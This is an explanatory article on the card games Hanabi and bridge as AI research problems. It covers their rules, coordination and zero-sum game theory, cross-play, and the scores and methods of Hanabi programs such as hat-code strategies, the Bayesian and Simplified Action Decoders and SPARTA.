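# Hanabi and bridge in AI research, and why cooperative card games were not flagship benchmarks

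## The rules of Hanabi and bridge, and the terms used to study them

Hanabi and contract bridge are card games in which partners see different cards and have to help each other with very limited communication. Hanabi is a small game that the French designer Antoine Bauza published in 2010. In 2013 it won the Spiel des Jahres, the best-known German prize for board games. Bridge is about a century old and has a world federation, national leagues and professional players. AI researchers have worked on both, and in 2019 a group mostly from the laboratories DeepMind and Google Brain proposed Hanabi as a new challenge for the field. Neither game became a flagship benchmark as chess, Go and StarCraft did.

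### Hanabi

In Hanabi, two to five players form a single team. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ten cards in each colour: three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build a stack in each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards (four in a game of four or five players) facing outwards, so that everyone except the player holding them can see them.

On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player chooses one partner and one colour or number, then points out every matching card in that partner's hand, as in "your first and third cards are red." Each hint uses one of the team's eight shared information tokens. Discarding a card returns a token, unless the team already has all eight. A player may play a card without knowing what it is. If the card is the next one in its colour's sequence, it joins that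 colour's stack. If it isn't, it goes to the discards and the team loses one of its three lives. Completing a stack also returns a token. After discarding or playing a card, the player draws a new one.

The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the third life is gone, or one round after somebody draws the last card. Each card on a stack is worth a point, for a maximum of 25. Careless discards lower that maximum. For example, once both green 2s are in the discard pile, the players can no longer score the green 2, 3, 4 or 5.

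The supply of tokens limits how many hints a team can give. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculated in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a two-player team can give at most 29 hints if it is to get a perfect score, and the limit is lower with more players. When a two-player deck runs out, 40 cards have left the players' hands and 10 remain in them. A perfect score needs 25 plays, and at most two can happen after the deck runs out, so at least 23 of those 40 cards were played and at most 17 were discarded to earn a token. The team also starts with eight tokens and earns four from completed stacks (the fifth completed stack ends the game). Hints alone can't fully identify all 25 cards the team must play, since each has both a colour and a number, so good teams have to read more into an action than its literal content.

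Published Hanabi scores follow two different rules for a team that loses its third life. Under the printed rules, the team scores zero. Bard and colleagues note that much of the research before 2019 instead counted the cards the team had successfully played up to that point. A team that loses its third life with 18 cards on the stacks therefore scores 0 under the printed rules and 18 under the other method.

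The choice of rule also changes how a team should play, so agents trained under different rules learn slightly different games. Suppose that on the last turn, with 20 points on the stacks and one life left, a player holds a card that will fit with probability p. Under the strict rule, playing it scores 21p on average and a harmless move scores 20, so playing it is better only if p is above about 95 percent. Under the lenient rule, a failed play still scores 20, so playing the card is better whenever p is above zero.

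The size of the deck varies too. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses the strict rule, but with three colours and three numbers, so a perfect score is 9.

### Bridge

Four people play bridge in two partnerships, North and South against East and West. Each player holds 13 cards from a standard 52-card deck and at first sees only those. A deal has two stages, the auction and the play.

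In the auction the players speak in turn, and each either passes or bids. A bid consists of a number from one to seven and a trump suit (or "no trumps"), and it is a promise to win that many tricks on top of six. "Four spades" is a promise to win ten tricks with spades as trumps. There are 35 possible bids, and each bid must outrank the one before it. A player can also double an opponent's bid, which raises the points at stake. Once three players in a row have passed, the last bid becomes the contract, and the member of the winning partnership who first named its suit becomes the declarer.

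The opponent on the declarer's left leads the first card. The declarer's partner, the dummy, then lays all 13 cards face up, and the declarer chooses the cards for both hands. A trick is four cards, one from each hand. Players must follow the suit of the first card if they can. The highest trump wins, or the highest card of the suit led if nobody has played a trump, and the winning hand leads to the next trick. After 13 tricks, the declarer's side scores if it has won at least as many tricks as it promised, with large bonuses for ambitious contracts. Otherwise, the opponents score.

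A bid therefore commits the partnership to a number of tricks, and it is also almost the only way to tell a partner anything about 13 unseen cards before play begins. The rules forbid partners to inform each other by tone of voice or a meaningful pause. Law 73 of the game's code covers communication and tempo. The World Bridge Federation (WBF), the game's governing body, revised it in *Changes to the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge* (2023), and the new version took effect in January 2024.

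Strong cards win tricks whoever holds them, so the result of a single deal reflects luck as much as skill. Duplicate bridge, the tournament form, reduces the role of luck by having other players replay the same cards. In a team match, each team seats one pair at each of two tables. Team A's first pair plays the North-South cards at one table, and its second pair plays the East-West cards at the other. The match is scored on the difference between the two tables' results.

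An official scale converts that difference into International Match Points, or IMPs. Suppose that at the first table Team A's North-South pair bids four spades and takes ten tricks, for 620 points. At the second table Team B's pair, with the same cards, stops at three spades and also takes ten tricks, for 170. Team A is 450 points ahead, which the scale converts to 10 IMPs. The card play was equally good at both tables, so all 450 points come from the larger bonus for having promised ten tricks in advance, which gives some idea of how much the auction matters in bridge. The scale also compresses large differences, so 900 points is worth 14 IMPs and anything from 4,000 upwards is worth 24.

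Unlike duplicate bridge, Hanabi has no second table where the same deal is played, so researchers account for luck by averaging scores over many games. Bard and colleagues recommended at least 1,000.

### Zero-sum and common-payoff games

Hanabi is a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same score, so none gains at another's expense. Chess is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain equals the other's loss. *Examples of Games*, a set of game theory course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes the two kinds as pure coordination and pure competition.

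For a programmer, they differ in how much finding an equilibrium helps. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. A game can have several. In this zero-sum game, Row picks a row, Column picks a column, and Column pays Row the number where the row and column meet.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
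| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **C** | −1 | −2 | 3 |

A against X is an equilibrium. If Column plays X, Row gets 0 with A or B and loses 1 with C. If Row plays A, Column loses nothing with X or Y and loses 2 with Z. B against Y is also an equilibrium. Suppose Row has studied the first equilibrium and Column the second, and the two have never met. Row plays A and Column plays Y. Row still gets 0, and neither player could have done better by switching.

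This holds for every two-player zero-sum game, and *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023) includes a short proof. Let u(x, y) be Row's winnings, and suppose that (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are both equilibria. Row can't gain by leaving x₁ in the first equilibrium, so u(x₁, y₁) ≥ u(x₂, y₁). Column wants u to be small and can't gain by leaving y₂ in the second, so u(x₂, y₁) ≥ u(x₂, y₂). Row therefore wins at least as much in the first equilibrium as in the second. Swapping the labels gives the reverse, so both equilibria have the same value. The values of (x₂, y₁) and (x₁, y₂) lie between those of the two equilibria, so they are the same as well. Row can win at most u(x₁, y₁) against y₁, and x₂ wins that much, so Row can't gain by leaving x₂. Similar reasoning covers Column and the other pair, so (x₂, y₁) and (x₁, y₂) are also equilibria.

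This makes it easier to build a chess or poker program. Row can play A against anybody and never get less than 0. Bard and colleagues point out that a program for such a game can find any one equilibrium and have a guarantee against the worst possible opponent, without knowing anything about the opponent in advance.

The guarantee does not hold in a coordination game. In the standard example, which Jackson and colleagues also use, two drivers approach each other and each picks a side of the road. The table shows the payoff that both drivers receive.

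| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Right** | 0 | 1 |

Both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. If they choose different sides, both get 0. Each driver can understand the game perfectly and list all its equilibria, yet still not know which side the other will take. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem, and *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) makes the same point about programs that act separately, which need more than a list of equilibria to choose among them.

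Coordination games can also have bad equilibria. If both drivers choose a side of the road by tossing a coin, each gets 1/2 on average, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because both sides are equally good against a coin toss. Bard and colleagues describe a Hanabi equilibrium in which players don't try to convey anything through their choice of action or read anything into a partner's. A player who started signalling would gain nothing, because the others would ignore the signals.

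The theorem requires the game to have only two players as well as to be zero-sum. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) gives a three-player zero-sum voting game in which each player chooses 0 or 1 and a player in the minority loses. It is an equilibrium for all three to choose 0, and also for all three to choose 1. A newcomer who chooses 1 therefore loses if the other two choose 0.

### Conventions, self-play and cross-play

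Hanabi players face the drivers' problem many times in every game. One pair might agree that a colour hint means "play this card now" and a number hint means "keep this card", while another pair might agree on the reverse. Either system works. But if a player from the first pair joins one from the second and uses a number hint to save a 5, the partner will play it, and the team will probably lose a life and the only 5 of that colour.

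Such an agreement is a convention, a shared rule that gives an action a meaning beyond its meaning in the game's own rules. The term goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) summarizes his 1969 account of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem among alternatives. A convention can also make the absence of a hint informative. If partners always point out a playable card when they see one, a player who receives no hint learns that they probably have no playable card.

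Programs that learn Hanabi by trial and error arrive at conventions of their own, and two kinds of score show how much they lean on them. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, set out the definitions. Let J be the average score of a given team. The self-play score is J for a team made of copies of one agent, or of agents trained together. The cross-play score is J for a team whose members come from separate training runs or separate authors. With two players it is an average over both seatings, since the game may treat the first and second player differently:

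XP(π, ρ) = ½ [ J(π¹, ρ²) + J(ρ¹, π²) ]

Here π and ρ are two separately trained teams, and the raised number gives the seat. With several teams, a researcher fills in a square table with the score of every pairing. The average along the diagonal is the self-play score, the average of the other entries is the cross-play score, and the gap between them shows how far the agents depend on habits that only their own teammates share. Two teams that each average 24 with their own members and 4 when they swap members would have a gap of 20.

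A cross-play score means little unless the reader knows who the partners were. In zero-shot coordination, the aim is to play well at the first meeting with partners trained independently by the same method. Ad hoc teamwork is broader because the unfamiliar partners may come from any method or may be people. Most work on zero-shot coordination uses the partners that are easiest to produce, which come from repeated runs of one program with different random seeds.

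Pairing agents from separate runs of the same training method looks like an easy test of how well they play with unfamiliar partners, and Wolski and colleagues checked whether it is. They wrote 22 variants of one method, Other-Play, for a cooperative game called Yokai, and dropped the 11 that played poorly even in self-play. Agents from separate runs of the same variant averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different variants averaged 4.85. In that case, separate runs of the same variant were an adequate substitute for different variants. But the study covered one method in one game, and all the partners were trained in the same basic way, unlike human partners.

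### Where bridge falls

Bridge is common-payoff within a partnership, meaning that partners receive identical payoffs, and zero-sum between partnerships. Game theorists call this an adversarial team game, and *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names bridge as an example. Teammates hold different private information and can share it during the game only through their moves.

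Such a game becomes a two-player game again if each partnership is treated as a single player with a bad memory. The North-South player sees North's cards on North's turn and has forgotten them by South's turn. Carminati and colleagues show that the two descriptions are equivalent. The theorem about swapping equilibria therefore still applies between the partnerships, provided each side settles its whole plan beforehand. North-South can take their plan from one equilibrium and East-West theirs from another. The theorem does not apply within a partnership. If North follows one plan and South follows another, they may fail to coordinate, like the two drivers.

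Computing a strategy for the forgetful player is also much harder. Finding an equilibrium in a team game is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the games grow. Carminati and colleagues' method converts a team game into an ordinary two-player game, but the result can be exponentially larger, depending on how much each teammate knows that the other doesn't. In bridge, each partner starts with 13 cards that the other can't see.

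The need for teamwork also changes during a deal. The auction is two against two. Once the dummy's cards are on the table, the declarer plays both hands alone, while the defenders still have to coordinate without seeing each other's cards. *Public Information Representation for Adversarial Team Games* (2022) therefore lists the two defenders, not the declarer's side, as its bridge example of a team.

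Programmers have often simplified all this with double-dummy analysis, which finds the best play as if all four hands were visible. This shortcut can be inaccurate even at the very end of a deal. For a small bridge-like ending with three cards left, *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (2022) reports a game value of 0.66 with all cards visible and 0.57 with the cards hidden.

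## The 2019 proposal of Hanabi as an AI challenge

In February 2019, fifteen researchers, most of them at DeepMind and Google Brain, proposed Hanabi as a new test for AI and released free software for research on it. Two of them, Jakob Foerster of Oxford and Emilio Parisotto of Carnegie Mellon, did the work while at those laboratories. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the final version of the paper in 2020.

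Bard and colleagues presented Hanabi as the next in a line of games that had driven AI research, from checkers, backgammon and chess to Go, Atari video games and poker. Poker has hidden cards, but its players compete. None of these games had several players with different information working towards a shared goal. Earlier experiments on communication between programs had shared goals, but they often let the programs send messages without penalty through a separate channel, whereas in Hanabi every message is also a move.

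The researchers hoped Hanabi would draw attention to theory of mind, or reasoning about what another agent believes, wants and intends. They gave the example of a driver who comes up behind stopped cars, can't see why they have stopped, and infers that somebody is crossing the road.

Hanabi is also difficult for programs that learn by trial and error, which usually explore by trying an unusual action now and then. The meaning of a hint depends on all the situations in which a player would give it. If one player tries a new signal, the partner still reads it by the old code, so the experiment looks like a failure even if they would do better if both used the new code.

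### How one hint can get two cards played

With at most 29 hints for 25 cards, a team can't spell everything out. A hint that touches several cards at once conveys more, but not always anything useful. Bard and colleagues show this with a four-player position. The green and white stacks stand at 1 and the yellow stack at 2. The red and blue stacks are empty, and both green 2s are in the discard pile. It is Player 0's turn, and Player 0 sees these hands:

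| Player | Cards, in order |
|---|---|
| **1** | white 4, yellow 1, green 3, red 1 |
| **2** | red 5, blue 1, red 2, yellow 3 |
| **3** | blue 5, blue 3, blue 4, blue 2 |

Player 0 tells Player 1, "Your fourth card is red," because that card is the red 1, which is playable. A hint about Player 1's 1s would also include the yellow 1, which is useless because the yellow stack already has its 1. Telling Player 3 "all your cards are blue" would convey the most information, but Player 3 has nothing to play yet.

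The literal content of the hint isn't enough for Player 1 to act on. Player 1 can see two red cards in Player 2's hand. If Player 0 holds none, eight red cards are unaccounted for and three of them are 1s, so the hinted card is playable with a probability of only 3/8. But Player 1 can also consider why Player 0 gave the hint. Player 0 can see the card, wants the team to score, and passed up the chance to point out Player 2's playable blue 1, so the hint makes little sense unless the red card is playable. Player 1 might even infer, because Player 0 named the colour and not the number, that one of the other three cards is a 1 that can't be played.

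For this step, Player 1 has to reason about what Player 0 knows and intends. Player 0 has to reason one level further and expect Player 1 to do this, because otherwise the hint would encourage Player 1 to gamble.

The second step is the finesse, a well-known tactic among experienced players. Suppose Player 0 instead tells Player 2, "Your third card is a 2." Player 2 reasons as before that the card must be playable. The yellow 2 is already on its stack, both green 2s are gone, and the red and blue stacks have no 1 yet, so Player 2 concludes that it is the white 2. But the card is the red 2, and the team would lose a life if Player 2 played it now.

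But Player 1 moves before Player 2 and can see the red 2, so Player 1 can foresee Player 2's mistake and has to ask why a sensible partner would cause it. The hint is good only if Player 1 holds a red 1 where Player 0 could expect Player 1 to look for it, such as the most recently drawn card. Player 1 plays that card without any hint about it. Player 2 then plays the supposed white 2, which goes safely on the red stack, so the team has played two cards using one hint token.

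Player 2 needs only the simple inference from the first example. Player 1 has to infer that Player 0 foresaw that Player 2 would mistake the red 2 for the white 2, which is a belief about a belief about a false belief. Player 0 has to predict both that Player 2 will make this mistake and that Player 1 will discover it.

### The two challenges

Bard and colleagues proposed two challenges. In the first, self-play, one learning process controls the whole team and looks for a strategy with a high average score. They suggested two regimes for self-play: one allows at most 100 million training steps, where a step is one player's turn, and the other has no limit on time or computing power. They chose the 100 million limit from the learning curves of one of their own programs, and encouraged others to try for good results with far fewer steps, closer to what human teams need.

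The second challenge is ad hoc teamwork. The researchers proposed giving the program the records of ten games that its new partners have played among themselves. The program then takes one partner's seat for a single game, after which the testers wipe its memory of that team. They repeat this at least 1,000 times for each team, using at least 100 different sets of sample games. In games of three or more players, copies of one partner fill all the other seats, so that a clash between two strangers doesn't count against the program. The researchers also considered letting the program play ten warm-up games instead. They preferred sample games because the program can watch the partners coordinating properly, and the test concentrates on whether it can recognize their intentions.

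The proposal called for a varied pool of partners but did not specify who they should be, with the expectation that standard pools would follow. Four years later, *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reported that the details were still open and that most research had moved to the narrower problem of partners trained by the same method. When leading programs practised with new kinds of partner in that study, they needed millions of samples of play to adapt well, whereas ten games of Hanabi contain fewer than 1,000 moves.

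The Hanabi Learning Environment software takes about a tenth of a millisecond per turn on an ordinary processor. By default, it tracks what each hint has revealed, including that the cards a hint did not touch lack the named colour or number. "The Hanabi Challenge" treats remembering cards as a distraction for both people and programs. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, the code last changed in February 2023, and its owners have since archived it.

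### The first learning results

The researchers trained two existing kinds of learning program on the game. Rainbow estimates the value of each possible action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. It trained for 100 million steps, and its only record of past moves was the most recent one. The Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent, or ACHA, adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly and uses a network with a memory. It trained for 20 billion steps. *A Cooperative Benchmark*, Bellemare's post announcing the project, equated this to about 166 million hours of human play at 30 seconds a move.

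The table gives the average self-play score of each agent's best run. A team that loses its third life scores zero. SmartBot is a program with handwritten rules that tracks what every player knows about each hand.

| Program | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| ACHA | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
| SmartBot | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 |

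The handwritten program outscored both learning programs at every team size, narrowly with two players and by more than three points with five. FireFlower, another handwritten program, uses conventions like those of human players and was designed to reach the perfect score of 25 rather than to raise its average. With two players it averaged 22.56, slightly less than ACHA, but it had a perfect score in 52.6 percent of games, compared with 15.1 percent for ACHA. A third learning program, the Bayesian Action Decoder, had a higher average and more perfect scores than all of these, but it had been tested on the full game only with two players.

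More training would probably not have closed the gap. The ACHA runs in the table copied good settings from one another as they trained. When Bard and colleagues turned off this copying and trained 50 two-player agents independently, about a third got stuck in bad equilibria, scoring below 15 points.

The agents from the runs that did well had learned different codes. One used colour hints to mark its partner's fourth card as safe to discard, while another used the choice of colour to show which card to play. Teams that mixed these agents scored little more than zero. Rainbow, by contrast, learned nearly the same strategy every time, in which a number hint usually meant that the newest card was playable.

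### Hanabi programs before 2019

The earliest published work on Hanabi AI known to Bard and colleagues was Osawa's *Solving hanabi* (2015), which used the game to test how people adjust to each other's reactions. In a related paper in Japanese, *Estimation of Own State by Opponent's Behavior in Cooperative Game Hanabi*, Osawa compared several simple strategies. One simulated the partner's viewpoint to infer its own cards from the partner's moves. It outscored a strategy without that step and came close to the average human score. Other researchers soon reached much higher scores with codes borrowed from hat-guessing puzzles, but these codes work only if every player uses the same one.

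A competition at a 2018 conference in Maastricht had already tested the two problems separately. Walton-Rivers, Williams and Bartle, in *The 2018 Hanabi competition*, describe a "mirror" track, in which programs played with copies of themselves, and a "mixed" track, in which they played with seven partners whose identities the entrants did not know. James Goodman's program won both, averaging 20.57 in the mirror track and 13.24 in the mixed track. The runner-up was three points behind in the first and less than half a point behind in the second. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table above, because the competition let teams keep their points after losing the third life.

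For the mixed track, Goodman had added a component that guessed which of several known strategies a partner was following, but the organizers saw no clear benefit from it. The winner's results depended much more on the partner, ranging from 18.71 with the best to 3.48 with the worst. The winner averaged 4.61 with a partner whose only rule for playing cards came from the finesse.

Goodman's program also used a ready-made convention, "playable now", in which a hint about a card means its holder should play it. Goodman's paper on the method, *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019), compares Hanabi to bridge with a single team, because human players tend to form conventions in both games.

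### Does success require theory of mind?

Bard and colleagues wrote that techniques for theory-of-mind reasoning would be "crucial for success in Hanabi." Their evidence came mostly from human players. Beginners point out playable cards in their first game and confidently play cards they know only partly. Written guides to advanced play explain conventions through questions such as "Why did B give that clue?" They admitted that this was hard to quantify. They also found it suggestive that the Bayesian Action Decoder, which tracks what the players could believe, had the best two-player score.

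One objection is that a fixed code can replace reasoning about other players' intentions. A program with a rule that the hint means "playable now" plays the red 1 in the example without considering what Player 0 wants. A programmer could also write a rule for the finesse, telling the program to play its newest card if the hint is about to make the next player misplay. People do something similar. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (2024) observes that the H-group conventions, a published system used by players on the site hanab.live, build theory-of-mind reasoning into the actions themselves, so that playing well becomes more like following a learned convention. Someone had to work out the finesse originally, but a player who learned it from a guide may only be applying a rule.

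Later evidence on scores mostly favours the objection. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* compared two-player human games from hanab.live with agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that controls how much an agent infers from past moves. The agent at the highest level had clearly learned the red-hint inference. When it played a card straight after a colour hint, the literal information implied a 41.1 percent chance of failure, but it failed only 0.8 percent of the time. It rarely used anything like a finesse, though. Plays that followed a colour hint about a different card made up 0.28 percent of its plays, compared with 2.64 percent of the humans'. When the humans played a card with no hints on it in that situation, the literal information implied a 69.6 percent chance of failure, but they failed only 5.7 percent of the time.

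The agent nevertheless averaged 24.16 points, against 18.52 for the human games. This gap somewhat overstates the agent's advantage, because the human games covered all levels of skill, and a second collection selected for high scores averaged 23.45. Still, a team can evidently score very well while almost never using the tactic that Bellemare called the "apex of strategic communication" in the game.

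Hu, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination*, looked directly for finesses in three-player games. Three kinds of learned agent made none on their own. The researchers then forced the first two players to carry out a finesse and checked whether the third would complete it. The learned agents completed it in 32 to 43 percent of cases. A program trained on records of human games completed it in 86 percent, but started only one finesse in 1,183 opportunities.

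The same researchers then built a planning method that can find finesses without a rule for them. It starts from a strategy that all the players know, and pairs hints that this strategy would never produce with surprising responses the next player could make. Using only common knowledge, it calculates which response would help the team most if the hint were deliberate. The first player gives the unexpected hint only if the cards they can see make the pair of moves better than normal play. The second player sees a hint that normal play rules out, does the same calculation and makes the matching response.

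When added to the program trained on human games, one version of the method made 51 finesses in 200 suitable positions, and another made 62. An earlier search method, which changes only one player's moves at a time, made 15. Over full games, the first version raised the average score from 17.8 to 23.54, although much of that gain may come from other surprising moves it found. The method is much closer to working out why a partner made a move than a rule about newest cards is. But both players have to start from the same known strategy and run the same calculation, so the method still depends on an agreement made before the game.

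A self-play score can't show how the agents achieved it. *Position* (2024), a critique of theory-of-mind tests for language models, distinguishes an agent's beliefs about its own cards from the team's score, and notes that an agent could do well on the first and badly on the second. The reverse is also possible, and it makes the 2019 claim too strong for self-play, because agents can use a shared code to score highly without any general ability to understand other players.

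The idea that Hanabi tests theory of mind is more plausible for ad hoc teams, where a code is useless if the partner doesn't share it. *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (2021) emphasizes working out a stranger's beliefs and hinting strategy from only a few examples. Even so, a program might manage by keeping a list of known codes and guessing which one the partner uses, as Goodman's did in 2018. How well that would work depends on how many good strategies its partners might have learned and whether the list includes them.

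## Near-perfect self-play scores in Hanabi and what they leave out

When Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a challenge, one hand-coded program had already come close to solving the game for larger teams. Jeff Wu's WTFWThat, which uses a code based on a puzzle about hats, averaged 24.89 points with five players and scored a perfect 25 in 91.5 percent of games. The best learning program in the same comparison averaged 16.80.

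### The hat code

In the puzzle, five people each wear a red or a blue hat and can see every hat except their own. They guess their own colours aloud, one after another, and may agree on a plan beforehand. A good plan is for the first speaker to say "blue" if they see an odd number of blue hats and "red" otherwise. The first speaker will be right only half the time, but everyone else can work out their own colour. For example, a listener who hears "blue" and sees an even number of blue hats on the other listeners must be wearing blue.

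*How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (Cox, De Silva and colleagues, 2015) turned this plan into a strategy for five-player Hanabi. Each hand of four cards has a recommendation numbered from 0 to 7, which takes the place of the hat colour. Numbers 0 to 3 mean playing the first, second, third or fourth card, and 4 to 7 mean discarding the corresponding card. Everyone who can see a hand gives it the same number because they all follow a fixed list of priorities: a playable 5 comes first, then the lowest playable card, then a card that has become useless, and so on.

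The player giving the hint adds up the numbers for the four partners' hands, divides by 8 and signals the remainder with one of eight kinds of hint. A number hint to the first, second, third or fourth partner clockwise stands for 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a colour hint to the same partners stands for 4, 5, 6 or 7. It doesn't matter which colour or number the player names.

Suppose the four recommendations are 2, 5, 0 and 7. They add up to 14, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 8, so the player gives a colour hint to the third partner. Each partner then subtracts the three recommendations they can see from 6, and adds 8 until the result is between 0 and 7.

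| Partner | Sum of the numbers this partner sees | Subtraction | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5 + 0 + 7 = 12 | 6 − 12 = −6 | 2 | Play third card |
| **2** | 2 + 0 + 7 = 9 | 6 − 9 = −3 | 5 | Discard second card |
| **3** | 2 + 5 + 7 = 14 | 6 − 14 = −8 | 0 | Play first card |
| **4** | 2 + 5 + 0 = 7 | 6 − 7 = −1 | 7 | Discard fourth card |

In five-player Hanabi, one hint can give each of the other four players a separate instruction, even though the hint can carry only one of eight messages. Each instruction is assigned a number, and the hint encodes the sum of the four numbers modulo eight. Each partner can work out the other three players' numbers from the cards they see, then subtract them from the sum to find their own.

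A hint's instructions can go out of date. If two partners each hold a red 2, the hint may tell both to play it, and the second red 2 played will lose the team a life. Players using this strategy therefore follow a play instruction only if nobody has played a card since the hint, or if only one person has and the team has made fewer than two mistakes. HatBot, a program that uses these recommendations, averaged 22.56 points with five players in Bard and colleagues' tests.

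Cox and colleagues' stronger strategy uses the same arithmetic to tell players what their cards are. Everyone uses only public information to keep track of what each card could be. The hint concerns the card in each hand that seems most likely to be playable. Suppose one of these cards has 16 possible identities, three of which are no longer useful. One of the eight numbers covers those three, six numbers cover one identity each, and the last covers the remaining seven. If the card is one of those seven, a second hint will identify it. In simulations, this strategy got a perfect score more than 75 percent of the time.

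Wu's program WTFWThat refines the simpler hint code of Cox and colleagues. According to O'Dwyer's *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018), Wu found more ways to tell hints apart, for instance by whether a hint touches the partner's leftmost card. In a four-player game, this gives the program at least nine distinct signals and usually twelve. O'Dwyer doubted that people could use such codes, although Cox and colleagues thought that players could learn the simpler one with a little practice.

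The hat code depends on having several listeners. With two players there is only one, and WTFWThat's average falls to 19.45.

### The Bayesian Action Decoder

Learning programs made most of their progress in the two-player game. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) starts from the problem of interpreting a partner's moves. To understand a move, a player has to consider what the partner believed, including what the partner believed about the player's own beliefs, and so on without end.

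Their program, BAD for short, avoids this by using a public belief, which is a probability for each possible set of hidden cards, calculated only from what everyone at the table knows. All the players do the same calculation, so they get the same answer.

On each turn, the program uses the public belief to choose a plan for the player who is about to move. The plan has to specify a move for every hand the partner might have. A simple plan would be "name red if your partner's newest card is playable, and otherwise discard." The player looks at the partner's cards and makes the move that the plan specifies for them. Because everyone knows the plan, everyone can then rule out all the hands for which it specified a different move. Written as a formula, the update is:

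P(f | u, plan) ∝ 1[plan(f) = u] × P(f)

Here f is a possible hand, u is the move, and the term in square brackets is 1 if the plan specifies u for that hand and 0 otherwise. If the newest card had a 30 percent chance of being playable before a red hint, the hint raises that to 100 percent under the simple plan.

This also helps with the problem that new signals look like failures when the partner interprets them by the old code. During training, BAD tries random plans instead of random moves. The players share the random numbers used to pick the plan, so the partner can always interpret the new signal correctly.

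A two-player game can begin with about 62 trillion combinations of hands, too many to list, so BAD keeps a separate probability for each card and estimates the update from a sample of hands. After 16.3 billion training steps, the best agent averaged 24.17 points under the rule that lets a team keep its points after losing the third life, and 23.92 under the strict rule. It got a perfect score in 58.6 percent of games. Foerster and colleagues give 24.9 as the best known average for players who cheat by looking at their own cards.

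The agent had learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. The partner played that card next after more than 80 percent of these hints. About 40 percent of the agent's information about hidden cards came from conventions like this one, and the rest came from the literal content of hints and from counting cards.

David Wu, who wrote the FireFlower program, looked through some of the games and admired the early play, but found clear mistakes near the end. In one game, the players only had to play cards they already knew, but one gave a misleading hint instead, and the other then discarded a useful 4. Wu suggested that training may do little to correct such mistakes because each lowers the average score by only a small fraction of a point.

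BAD's explicit belief calculation accounted for only part of its score. Under the lenient rule, a neural network with memory but no such calculation came within about a quarter of a point of BAD.

### The Simplified Action Decoder

Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a simpler way to keep random exploration from spoiling the signals. Suppose a player picks at random from 20 possible moves a tenth of the time, and otherwise names red only in a situation that comes up once in 100 turns. The player then names red on purpose in 0.9 percent of turns and by accident in 0.5 percent, so a partner who hears "red" can be only about 65 percent sure that the situation has come up. This makes rare but useful signals hard to learn.

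During training, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) shows a player's partner both the move the player made and the move the player would have made without random exploration. The partner can learn the players' signaling code from the second move. The random moves stop after training, so the two moves are always the same and the players need no extra information in real games.

The best of 13 SAD agents averaged 24.08 with two players, a new record. It was also trained to predict hidden features of the game. SAD's new idea contributed little to this result, since similar agents without it reached 23.97 in their best run, slightly better than BAD under the strict rule. Most of the gain over ACHA's 22.73 must therefore have come from other improvements in training. For instance, Hu and Foerster's agents learned from a store of past games, prioritizing those in which their predictions had been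 furthest off, and the software ran 6,400 games at once on a single machine.

SAD helped more with five players, where its best score was 23.01, compared with 21.80 for the strongest agent without it. SAD's score was still almost two points below WTFWThat's. Hu and Foerster suggested that their method falls short because it doesn't explicitly explore different conventions.

### SPARTA

BAD and SAD choose their moves without looking ahead. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) added lookahead with a method called SPARTA. It starts from a blueprint, a complete strategy that all the players know, and tries to improve on it during the game. The blueprint can be a learned agent or a handwritten program.

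In the simpler version, one player searches and everyone else follows the blueprint. The searching player keeps a list of all the possible situations, with a probability for each, and updates it after every move by a partner:

new probability ∝ old probability × P(partner's move | situation, blueprint) × P(what the player then sees | situation, move)

The searching player then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the player has narrowed their own hand to three equally likely possibilities. Under the blueprint, the partner discards on seeing either of the first two and gives a hint on seeing the third. If the partner discards, the probability of the third hand drops to zero and the other two rise to one half each.

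On the searching player's turn, SPARTA draws situations from the list and simulates the rest of the game many times for each legal move, assuming everyone follows the blueprint after that move. It plays the move with the best average score if the estimated gain over the blueprint's move is more than 0.05 points, and otherwise follows the blueprint.

Lerer and colleagues proved that this can't make the team much worse on average:

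V(search) − V(blueprint) ≥ −2TΔ|A| / √N

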